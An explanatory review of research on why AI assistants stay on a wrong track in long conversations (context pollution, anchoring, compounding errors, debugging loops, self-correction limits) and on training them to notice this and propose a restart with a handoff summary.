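# Training AI Assistants to Notice When a Conversation Has Gone Wrong and Propose a Restart

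## What does it mean for a conversation to go wrong, and what is a restart?

A restart means continuing a task from a fresh context, with or without a summary of the old one. The context is all the text a model reads before it writes its next message, including its own earlier messages. Many papers call a restart a reset. People who use chatbots and coding assistants already restart by hand when a conversation has gone astray, by opening a new one and describing the task again. They have to notice for themselves that the old conversation is no longer worth continuing, and remember what to carry over. An assistant could in principle make that judgement and suggest a restart to the user. Researchers have worked on most of the parts, such as detecting errors, repairing a context and rewinding an agent's work, but nobody appears to have trained or measured the whole behaviour, in which an assistant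 proposes a restart to a person.

### What the model reads at each turn

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not remember a conversation from one message to the next. As Barry and Hines (2026) describe in *Mutable Transcripts*, chat software usually stores the conversation as a list of alternating user and assistant messages and sends the whole list to the model every time the user writes something. When the user sends a tenth message, the model also receives the user's nine earlier messages and its own nine replies. The list records who wrote each message but does not mark which of the assistant's statements were guesses, so a guess from the second turn becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the eleventh.

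In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 729 replies within 150 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A second model then checked the replies for context pollution, which occurs when outdated or mistaken material in the context affects later answers. It flagged 14.3% of the replies, and 39.3% of the conversations had at least one flagged reply. In one example, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for another method instead. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the old method, which caused a bug. When the earlier reply was removed, the model wrote correct code.

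Long contexts can make a model's answers worse regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also tested whether length explained the pollution. For 96 of the flagged replies, they replaced every earlier assistant message with irrelevant text of the same length and generated the reply again. The second model found no pollution in any of the new replies. This is evidence against length alone as the explanation, though the test is fairly easy to pass because code cannot carry over from a reply that has been removed. Pollution is also one reason models do worse when a task arrives over several messages than when it arrives in one. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports an average drop of 39%, citing Laban and colleagues.

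An agent is a model that can use tools as well as reply, for example by running a program or opening a file. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, manages the context and can intervene. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, all of which stay in the context. The provider can reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which reduces the work of rereading a long history. Editing an early message or starting again loses this benefit.

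### Three failures and an example

In this invented example, a user has a program that calculates delivery dates, and one of its tests has begun to fail. For an order placed on 1 March, the test expects 4 March but the program gives 3 March. The user pastes the error into a coding assistant and asks for a fix that doesn't change the program's public functions. A date that is off by one day often points to a time-zone bug, so the assistant blames time zones and adds a conversion to universal time. The test still fails, and so does another test that used to pass. The assistant treats the new failure as further evidence of a time-zone bug and moves the conversion to a different function. When that changes nothing, it writes a fixed time zone into the settings. After three patches, the program still gives 3 March. The actual cause is a data file of the carrier's delivery times, which nobody has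 updated since the carrier changed its schedule and which the assistant has never opened.

A bad framing is a misreading of the task. Here "find out why this test fails" turned into "fix the time zones", and all the later work went into the wrong problem. An assistant can also misread a user's words. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a traveller who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. The paper models the assistant's working state as a set of candidate answers that each exchange narrows. If the misreading removes the right flight at the second turn, that flight is still missing at the tenth, and every flight the assistant can then propose is wrong. The traveller's refusal shows that there was an error, but not where it occurred.

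Agents that diagnose faults in computer systems do the same. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) calls the pattern anchoring: the model settles on one hypothesis early and fails to list or explore others. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair failing systems, describes a run in which the agent several times named the command that had caused the fault but still concluded that the problem was memory. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a bug report focused on one part of a program, so agents narrowed their search to that part's folder, which did not contain the faulty code. They ended with what the paper calls a "wrong but coherent diagnosis". The coherence makes a bad framing hard for the agent to notice, because each new search is limited to places the framing already suggested.

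A compounding error is an early mistake that later work builds on. In the date example, the first patch broke a second test, and the assistant then built on that patch. Simple arithmetic shows why long tasks are vulnerable to this. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t, which falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 at 99.9%.

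Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out this calculation and showed that real models depart from it. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the history. The more errors the history held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even when the models were larger. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not affected. Such models are now common, so this effect probably matters less than it did in 2025. But the task was addition with the plan supplied, so the results may not carry over to a different sort of mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis.

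Later work on agents supports this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) separates root mistakes, which the agent originates, from cascades, which follow from something earlier. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, are the largest category of mistakes, but only 35% of them are root mistakes. The first mistake in a run is most often one of reasoning or planning, and agents rarely catch and undo it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically occurred early and its symptoms appeared much later. The point where symptoms appear is therefore a poor guide to how far back one has to go.

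In a debugging loop, an assistant keeps trying variants of one failed fix. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) studied coding agents in daily use at Meta. Its signs of a loop include three or more similar tool calls in a row and repeated edits to the same file without progress. A language-model classifier found loops in 5.2% of nearly 43,000 runs, and failures to follow the user's instructions in 16%. The second category is broader and includes many bad framings. Better models evidently do not improve on every kind of failure at once. Of two Anthropic models from late 2025, the stronger one, Opus 4.5, followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but looped more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

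Repetition alone does not make a loop. The prompt *TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses to judge coding agents treats changing failures as a sign of real progress. By that standard, the newly broken test in the date example might count as progress, even though the assistant broke it.

The three failures often occur together. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) examined 150 software problems that at least one of three tools had failed to fix, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The agents among these tools tended to get stuck in repetitive loops late in the repair, and the most common cause of failure was flawed reasoning that led the agent to persist with a flawed plan. A loop is therefore often the later result of a bad framing. Published taxonomies divide failures more finely. *AgentAtlas* (2026), for example, has separate categories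 for misreading the goal, failing to respond to an earlier mistake and contaminated memory, and it gives each failure a single label. A single label can mislead when choosing a remedy. If the assistant in the example breaks the loop by trying a new kind of time-zone patch, it stops repeating itself but is still acting on the original misreading.

### From carrying on to starting blank

An assistant in this position can respond in seven ways, which the table lists by how much they discard. The first three discard nothing, though asking the user a question requires them to reply.

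| Response | What it discards | In the date example |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Nothing | The assistant writes a fourth patch |
| Correct in place | Nothing; it adds a correction | A new message rules out time zones, and the work continues beneath it |
| Ask the user | Nothing | The assistant asks whether any data the test reads has changed |
| Selective repair | The suspect parts of the context | The time-zone diagnosis goes; the error and the user's constraint stay |
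| Rollback | Everything after a saved point, in the context and in the files | Conversation and code return to their state before the first patch |
| Restart with a handoff summary | The whole context, apart from a short statement of goal, constraints, findings and failed attempts | A new context opens with the failing test, the constraint and a note that three time-zone patches did not help |
| Blank restart | The whole context | The user pastes the original error into a new chat |

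These options are not listed in order of merit. Carrying on is sometimes right because agents resolve some errors through their own later steps, which researchers call self-recovery. Correcting in place takes little effort, but the old diagnosis stays in the text, and *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* notes that it may still anchor the next answer. A blank restart removes both the diagnosis and the record that it failed. In the date example, a fresh model might well attribute the same one-day difference to time zones again.

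Selective repair covers a range of methods. Morosini and colleagues estimate the probability that each of the assistant's inferences ruled out what the user wanted. Depending on that probability, their system leaves the context alone, checks the most suspect inference with the user, or removes it. In Barry and Hines's method, the user describes a change in ordinary language and a model rewrites the whole conversation to match. Assistant omission is a blunter method that deletes all of the assistant's messages and keeps the user's. It works for self-contained turns, which the model can answer from the user's messages alone, but fails for a referential turn such as "sharpen sentence 2", because the sentence exists only in what the assistant wrote.

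Coding tools already offer several of these responses as commands. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026) tells users of the company's coding agent that after any turn they can continue, rewind to an earlier message, or clear the session and start again from a brief they write themselves. It recommends responding to a failed approach by rewinding to just after the model read the useful files and telling it what did not work. Anthropic's glossary explains that Claude Code saves a copy of files before editing them, so a rewind can restore the code, the conversation or both.

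The same tools also compact conversations, which is easy to confuse with restarting them. In compaction, the harness replaces a long history with a summary when it nears the context window, the most text a model can take in at one time. The trigger is length, and the summary can carry over an early misreading. Anthropic's account of its harness for long-running coding distinguishes compaction, after which the same agent continues with a shortened history, from a reset, which gives a fresh agent a clean slate and a structured handoff but adds complexity and takes more tokens and time. In that account, resets were essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could be dropped with Opus 4.5. Newer models can still need restarts, because those resets addressed a tendency to wrap up work early as the context filled, and a model without that tendency can still misread a bug report.

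### Five steps

To propose a restart well, an assistant has to do five things. First, it has to notice that the conversation has gone wrong, which in the date example means seeing that three patches share one untested assumption. Second, it has to decide whether restarting would be better than carrying on. If carrying on would have worked at least as well, the restart is called a false restart, and a user who sees many of them will presumably stop listening. Third, it has to choose what to keep. In the example, it should keep the failing test, the instruction about public functions and the list of failed patches, but not the claim that time zones are to blame. Fourth, it has to propose the restart in terms the user can judge. Fifth, it has to resume the work, using what it learned from the old attempt and removing the three useless patches from the code.

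At present, users do much of this themselves. Anthropic's guide to good practice with Claude Code advises them to clear the session after two failed corrections and write a better opening prompt, so they have to notice the problem, decide to restart and summarize what matters. Research systems automate those steps but tend not to propose the restart to the user. Nanda and colleagues' system monitors an agent's run and inserts guidance that the user never sees. The method in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* rebuilds the context inside the harness before the assistant's next turn. Neither asks the user whether to start again, so neither can show how people would respond.

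### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Reinforcement learning is one way to train such behaviour into a model. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule or another model grades the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers don't have to write out the ideal answer, but they do have to decide what earns a high score. The model will learn whatever the score rewards, including behaviour they didn't intend.

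GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a widely used version. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO scores each against the group's average. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the prompt is the date conversation after the third patch, and two of eight sampled continuations end with the bug fixed. Those two get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful continuations get an advantage of about +1.73 and the rest about −0.58, and training shifts the model towards the successful ones. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO also can't reinforce a habit that never appears in the samples. If none of the eight continuations proposes a restart, it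 has no proposal to reward, however well one would have worked.

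## Why does a model stay on the wrong track after the user corrects it?

Suppose the user in the date example tells the assistant after the third patch that time zones have nothing to do with the bug. The model would then read that correction after three replies that all assume a time-zone bug. Experiments suggest that such corrections often fail, even when the same information would have been enough in a new conversation. Some researchers think this happens because the model's own earlier answers influence it, while others think it happens because users write vague messages.

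### One task, told at once or in pieces

The 39% drop mentioned earlier comes from a large simulation in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took tasks with complete instructions and split each instruction into pieces, which they call shards. In one maths problem, the model has to work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A language model drafted the pieces, and the researchers reviewed every set by hand. They dropped any instruction if models given all its pieces at once scored less than 80% of what they scored on the original.

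GPT-4o mini played the user. It could see the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The assistant could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem. The conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or the pieces ran out. Its best attempt counted, so it could have several tries, compared with only one when the instruction came in a single message.

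The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, table captions and document summaries, and solving school maths problems. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations, using about 100 instructions per task and ten runs of each. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and strong models lost roughly as much as weak ones. The 39% is a relative loss, so a model that scored 80 from a single message would score about 49.

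The repeated runs let the researchers separate two kinds of loss. A fall from 90% to 60% could mean that a model now always fails three more problems in every ten, or that it sometimes fails nearly all of them. The researchers defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving about 50 points between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went. Making their word choice as predictable as possible didn't solve the unreliability. At that setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points when it got the full instruction at once and about 30 when it got the instruction in pieces, because one different word early on can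 change the rest of the conversation.

When the researchers joined the pieces into one fresh message, the models scored 95.1% of their original result, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. The joined message resembles a restart with a handoff summary, though an ideal one, since it included every requirement and the conversation had uncovered nothing else that needed saving.

A smaller experiment with two models compared this with correcting the assistant in the same conversation. In one version, the user gave the requirements over several turns, then told the assistant that its earlier solutions were wrong, listed every requirement again and asked for another try. In another version, the user repeated all the earlier requirements at every turn.

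| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Pieces joined in one fresh message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| The same, repeating earlier pieces each turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Pieces over several turns, then a correction and full list | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The correction helped a lot, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than it did with the same list in a fresh conversation, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. Although both models are now old, this is the study's most direct evidence that a complete and explicit correction can work less well than starting a new conversation.

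Laban and colleagues suspected that the problem starts when a model answers too early. On the maths and Python tasks, models that first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since harder problems may also invite earlier answers. Earlier answers also affected later ones. Even correct programs written over several turns were 27% longer on average than those written from the full instruction, apparently because the model kept code it had written for requirements it had guessed.

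Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem. But the two models tested on translation did not have it, probably because they could translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones. The risk seems greatest when a new requirement changes the whole answer, as a corrected diagnosis does in debugging.

### Newer models lose less, but still lose

Laban's team has repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

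Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the six tasks on two more recent models and three older ones. On a 100-point scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original test, so the newer set-up is evidently milder, and better models don't explain the whole difference between the two sets of results. In the newer test, GPT-5.6 Luna still lost about 70% as many points as GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the best score from a single message but not the smallest loss, so doing well on complete instructions doesn't guarantee doing well in conversation.

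*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the effect beyond the original six tasks, in questions that require a model to combine several facts, whether or not the model could look up documents. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

### The pull of earlier answers

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model's earlier answers affect its last one. In some conversations, the user added information piece by piece. In others, the user started with a complete problem that had some wrong values, then corrected them one at a time. Although these mistakes were the user's, the model still had to give up the reasoning it had built on them.

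Contextual inertia is one study's term for a model's tendency to keep to its earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4o rate whether each final answer followed the steps and structure of the previous answer weakly, moderately or strongly. Most followed it strongly, and the ratings had almost the same distribution whether the conversation ended in a right answer or a wrong one. Staying close to a good answer is harmless, but the models seemed to stay just as close to one that was leading them astray. The measure is rough, however, because it has only three levels and classifies the earlier conversation by its final outcome, without checking whether the previous answer contained an error.

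The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the cause of each failed conversation as an earlier wrong answer, an earlier answer that was acceptable but became misleading once more information arrived, or a new mistake in the last turn. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90% of failures to earlier answers. That share is probably somewhat high, because the researchers kept only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time from a single message, which removed many of the failures caused by difficulty alone. GPT-4o also had the outcome when it judged each conversation, so it may have attributed failures to earlier answers too readily.

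A stronger test is to change the earlier answers and see whether the outcome changes. Huang and colleagues did this with real conversations, using GPT-5.2 and three smaller models, with GPT-5 as the judge. When they replaced all of the assistant's earlier messages with a placeholder, the replies got modestly worse but stayed on topic about as often. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked better than the placeholder, and often better than keeping the full text. Deleting the user's earlier messages as well made the replies substantially worse. Removing only the assistant's messages had a small effect partly because 36.4% of the users' messages were self-contained.

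The same study found context pollution in GPT-5.2's replies. The most common form, with 39 cases, was what the researchers call intent override, where the model continues the content or style of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. In an example from a smaller model, a user asked for reflections on a piece of code and the model wrote another version of the code. Omitting the assistant's earlier replies also recovered part of the performance lost on Laban and colleagues' maths problems. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail or decided that the problem was impossible, then kept relying on this in later turns.

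Li and colleagues tried a similar intervention on all six tasks. They replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. On tasks with a clear right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (51%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (15%). Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls and fell by 13 on code. Averaged over all models and tasks, the gain was only 2.7 points, compared with the average loss of about 19 points from receiving the task in pieces.

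Blanking the earlier answers recovered only about a seventh of the average loss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those answers cause 70 to 90% of failures. The method may explain part of the shortfall, since a history full of "Acknowledged" is unusual text and some of the user's messages may reply to questions that were no longer there. But a joined message both removes the assistant's answers and puts all the requirements side by side, and the second change probably matters too. If so, a restart should gain more from a well-written statement of the task than from deletion alone.

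Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the full instruction. They replaced one assistant reply at a time and let the model continue from there with the same user messages. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. A reply's recency made almost no difference to whether replacing it helped, so a user who removes only the latest answer may leave the harmful one in place. Some of the improvement was luck, since rerunning a conversation can change the score even when no reply is replaced. In 40 conversations where the researchers accounted for this, replacing a reply still raised the score by 8.5 points on average.

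### Do reasoning models escape?

A model's basic training teaches it to produce likely continuations of text, and a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is why errors in the history led to more errors in their running-sum experiment, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when every earlier answer in the history was correct, so length was not the main problem. Prompting models to check their work only partly solved self-conditioning, but removing the earlier turns did reduce it.

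Reasoning models, which reason in writing before they answer, were the exception in that experiment. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. The researchers give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models more to solve the task than to continue the text. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked through each new turn from scratch.

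Reasoning models also do worse on harder tasks when the context contains failed attempts. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 of them on maths, science, code and puzzles. With failed attempts in the context, their performance dropped and their new solutions were closer in structure to the failed ones. The drop was smaller for the most capable models than for small open ones. Labelling the failed attempt as incorrect generally didn't stop the models from repeating similar errors. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got steadily worse when it kept revising its own answers.

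The two studies may disagree because the planted errors in the running-sum task were bare numbers, whereas a failed solution contains an argument that a model can follow again. Failed debugging attempts are much more like failed solutions. In Laban and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions that a model can build on in later turns.

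Agents show a simpler version of the same behaviour. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents running on small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, even when the feedback on the failure is perfect. It also notes that clearing the context removes the diagnosis along with the failed call. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which very small models repeated a failed call more often when the researcher had deleted the failed step from their context than under any other treatment. The models in current products may behave differently, but the result suggests that a clean context is not always better.

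### Is the user's ambiguity to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They divide the model's job into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation),

where the sum runs over everything the user might mean. On their account, the model's ability to carry out a known intent stays the same over a conversation, and what suffers is its ability to infer the intent. Users write in fragments and leave things out. Many different intentions can lead to the same words, so the conversation may not contain enough information to tell them apart. The model then falls back on what an average user would want. A larger model only gets better at guessing what the average user wants, and so, they argue, neither scale nor better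 training alone can close the gap.

They support this with results from newer models on four of Laban and colleagues' tasks. GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% with full instructions to 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces, below the much older GPT-4o mini's 53.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. They also reanalysed the original results and report a nearly constant loss of about 60% across models. That figure looks like a misreading, because the models in the original table kept about 61% of their score and lost 39%. The broader observation still holds, because stronger models did not keep much more of their score than weaker ones.

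Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows rules that another model drew from five examples per task, each pairing a failed conversation with the full instruction. The mediator raised scores by 20 to 24 points. Restating the user's intent evidently helped more than recalling earlier turns. On GPT-4o mini, the mediator reached 73.9%, compared with 54.7% for an ordinary summary and 56.5% for a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns.

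But the mediator's success counts somewhat against the theory. The mediator had only the conversation and a few general rules, with no access to the user's private intentions, so most of what it needed must already have been in the conversation. One of its rules was to collect the details that the user had provided while "ignoring AI responses". That rule seems to address contextual inertia at least as much as ambiguity.

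Laban and colleagues' joined message raises the same problem. By the last turn, the model has read every piece that the joined message contains, plus its own replies. In the terms of information theory that Liu and colleagues use, extra text cannot on average leave an ideal reader less certain of the intent:

H(intent | user's messages, assistant's replies) ≤ H(intent | user's messages),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty. Yet real models do far better with the joined message. The information is present in both cases, and the models fail to use it when it is spread through a conversation. Ambiguity also cannot explain why GPT-4o fell short after the user had declared its solutions wrong and listed every requirement again.

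The ambiguity account is more convincing about how the trouble starts. In the first turns the information is missing, so the model has to guess or ask. The simulated users rarely objected to a wrong guess and mostly supplied the next detail, which a model could easily take as approval. Real users may do the same. In the date example, a user who pastes in the new test failure without comment hasn't told the assistant that its diagnosis is wrong.

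The evidence is strongest against the claim that training cannot close the gap between a model's accuracy in a conversation and its accuracy on a single complete message. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reduced the gap with reinforcement learning. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models that are small by current standards (3 to 14 billion parameters). They first taught each model to hold back or ask for details until it had enough information, then trained it to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered a single complete message. On maths problems, the trained models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 55.6% after the first stage and to 71.7% after the second, almost exactly its score when the messages were joined into one. Learning not to guess therefore recovered less than half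 of the loss, although part of the second stage's gain came from undoing a tendency to hold back too long.

These were school maths problems with a cooperative simulated user, and the smallest model became worse at answering single messages. In one preliminary check of corrections, the user stated false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on those problems as when the user had made no mistakes.

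## Can a model recognise its own mistakes?

If the user in the date example doesn't know that time zones have nothing to do with the bug, the assistant has to find out for itself. Four separate abilities could help. It could notice that something is wrong without knowing what. It could locate the error, which here is the original diagnosis rather than the latest patch. It could correct the error by dropping that diagnosis and looking for another cause. It could also predict whether a fourth patch would work.

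*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats sensing, locating and correcting errors as separate tasks, because a model can do well at one and badly at another. Selective repair and rollback require locating the error, but an assistant could propose a restart after only sensing trouble and predicting that continuing will fail. The assistant would still need a rough idea of the error to keep it out of the handoff summary.

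### Early results

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them. The models answered a question, looked for problems in the answer, then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers stopped the process as soon as the answer was right, which required already having the correct answers. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

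| Model and questions | First answer | After review, stopping at right answers | After two reviews, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Stopping the review once an answer is right ensures that the model never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The everyday-knowledge questions were also multiple choice, so each signal to continue ruled out an option. Without signals to stop or continue, reviewing lowered every score in the table. GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its maths answers, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. The researchers concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning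 was correct.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can locate mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and matching brackets, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The mistakes were unambiguous enough that human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where they were. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, only 52.9% of the time.

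The researchers then told PaLM 2 where each mistake was. The model kept the steps before it, wrote a different version of the faulty step and continued from there. This corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Going back to a random step corrected only 5 to 22%, so knowing the location helped, but some of the gain came just from trying again. The method is a small rollback, and it doesn't require the model to explain what was wrong.

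### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models are much better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested newer models on the same puzzles. The table shows how often four models correctly located the mistake. Two of them are versions of the same Qwen model, one with reasoning and one without.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3-30B without reasoning | Qwen3-30B with reasoning |
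|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 38.1% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Tracking objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% | 2.8% | 50.8% |

The GPT-4 figures come from showing the model a whole solution at once, which was not its best method in the original study. The two Qwen columns are a fairer comparison, and they show large gains on three puzzles and almost none on the other two. The claim that models cannot find reasoning errors is out of date for puzzles like these.

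The same study tested whether reasoning models recover from errors in their own unfinished reasoning. The researchers took problems that nine open models had all solved, cut each model's reasoning off at a chosen point, and altered the last step. For example, they added a faulty calculation, inserted an invented fact, or replaced the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the altered reasoning eight times. In most cases, it reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts, though early changes did more harm than late ones.

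Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to help a model recover. They appeared in about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning, became much more common after an alteration and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, expressions of doubt fell to about 7% and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. A handoff summary is also a rewrite, so one that turns guesses into confident statements might make the next model less likely to question them.

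Recovering from a faulty step also made the reasoning longer, by 9 to 32% in eight of the nine models and to nearly five times its usual length in the other. A right answer doesn't prove that a model noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates explicit corrections from silent bypasses, in which the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the planted error. Explicit corrections occurred in 27% of the altered continuations. A silent bypass is fine for a maths problem, but it doesn't give an assistant an explanation of the error to pass on to the user.

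### A faulty step and a wrong line of thought

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging result in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*. They placed an unhelpful line of thought at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The inserted thought was either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the right question, or a flawed attempt at the right question. They tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

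When asked whether these thoughts were helpful, most models recognised the rambling, the unrelated questions and the altered questions as unhelpful, but they were much worse at recognising an incorrect solution to the right question. Even when models could recognise a type of bad thought, they did not fully recover from it. Accuracy fell after every type of injected thought, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. The largest model was better than the smallest at recognising unrelated thoughts but worse at recovering from short ones.

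The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures after short unrelated thoughts. In 28, the model went on with the unrelated question. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but it only checked details within that line of thought. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most with incorrect solutions and full-length altered questions, but accuracy on those still reached at most about half its normal level. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

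The two studies overlap in the models they used, so the models can't explain the whole disagreement. The way the researchers altered the reasoning probably matters more. Von Recum and colleagues usually altered one step and left the model's own sound reasoning before it. Yang and colleagues put their injected thoughts first, so only the question could contradict them. The more optimistic study also shows a sign of this problem. On its logic puzzles, adding "Wait" usually raised the recovery rate by only a few points, but by about 20 points when an unrelated line of thought appeared a tenth of the way through. Without the prompt, the models evidently did not recover well from that kind of disruption.

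A bad framing in a conversation is closer to the injected thoughts than to a single faulty step, because it comes before the rest of the work. Von Recum and colleagues object that injected thoughts are unrealistic because they don't come from the model's own reasoning. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the drop, although a model might find its own misreading even harder to spot.

### When the mistake is the model's own

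Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on where the error appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

1 − P(right answer | error in its own answer) / P(right answer | error in the user's message).

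A model that recovers from 80% of errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own answers has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%, so they often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't use it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot in the open models by 89.3%.

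Training data probably explains much of this. Ordinary training examples are polished answers that almost never show someone noticing a mistake partway through, while examples written by reasoning models contain many such moments.

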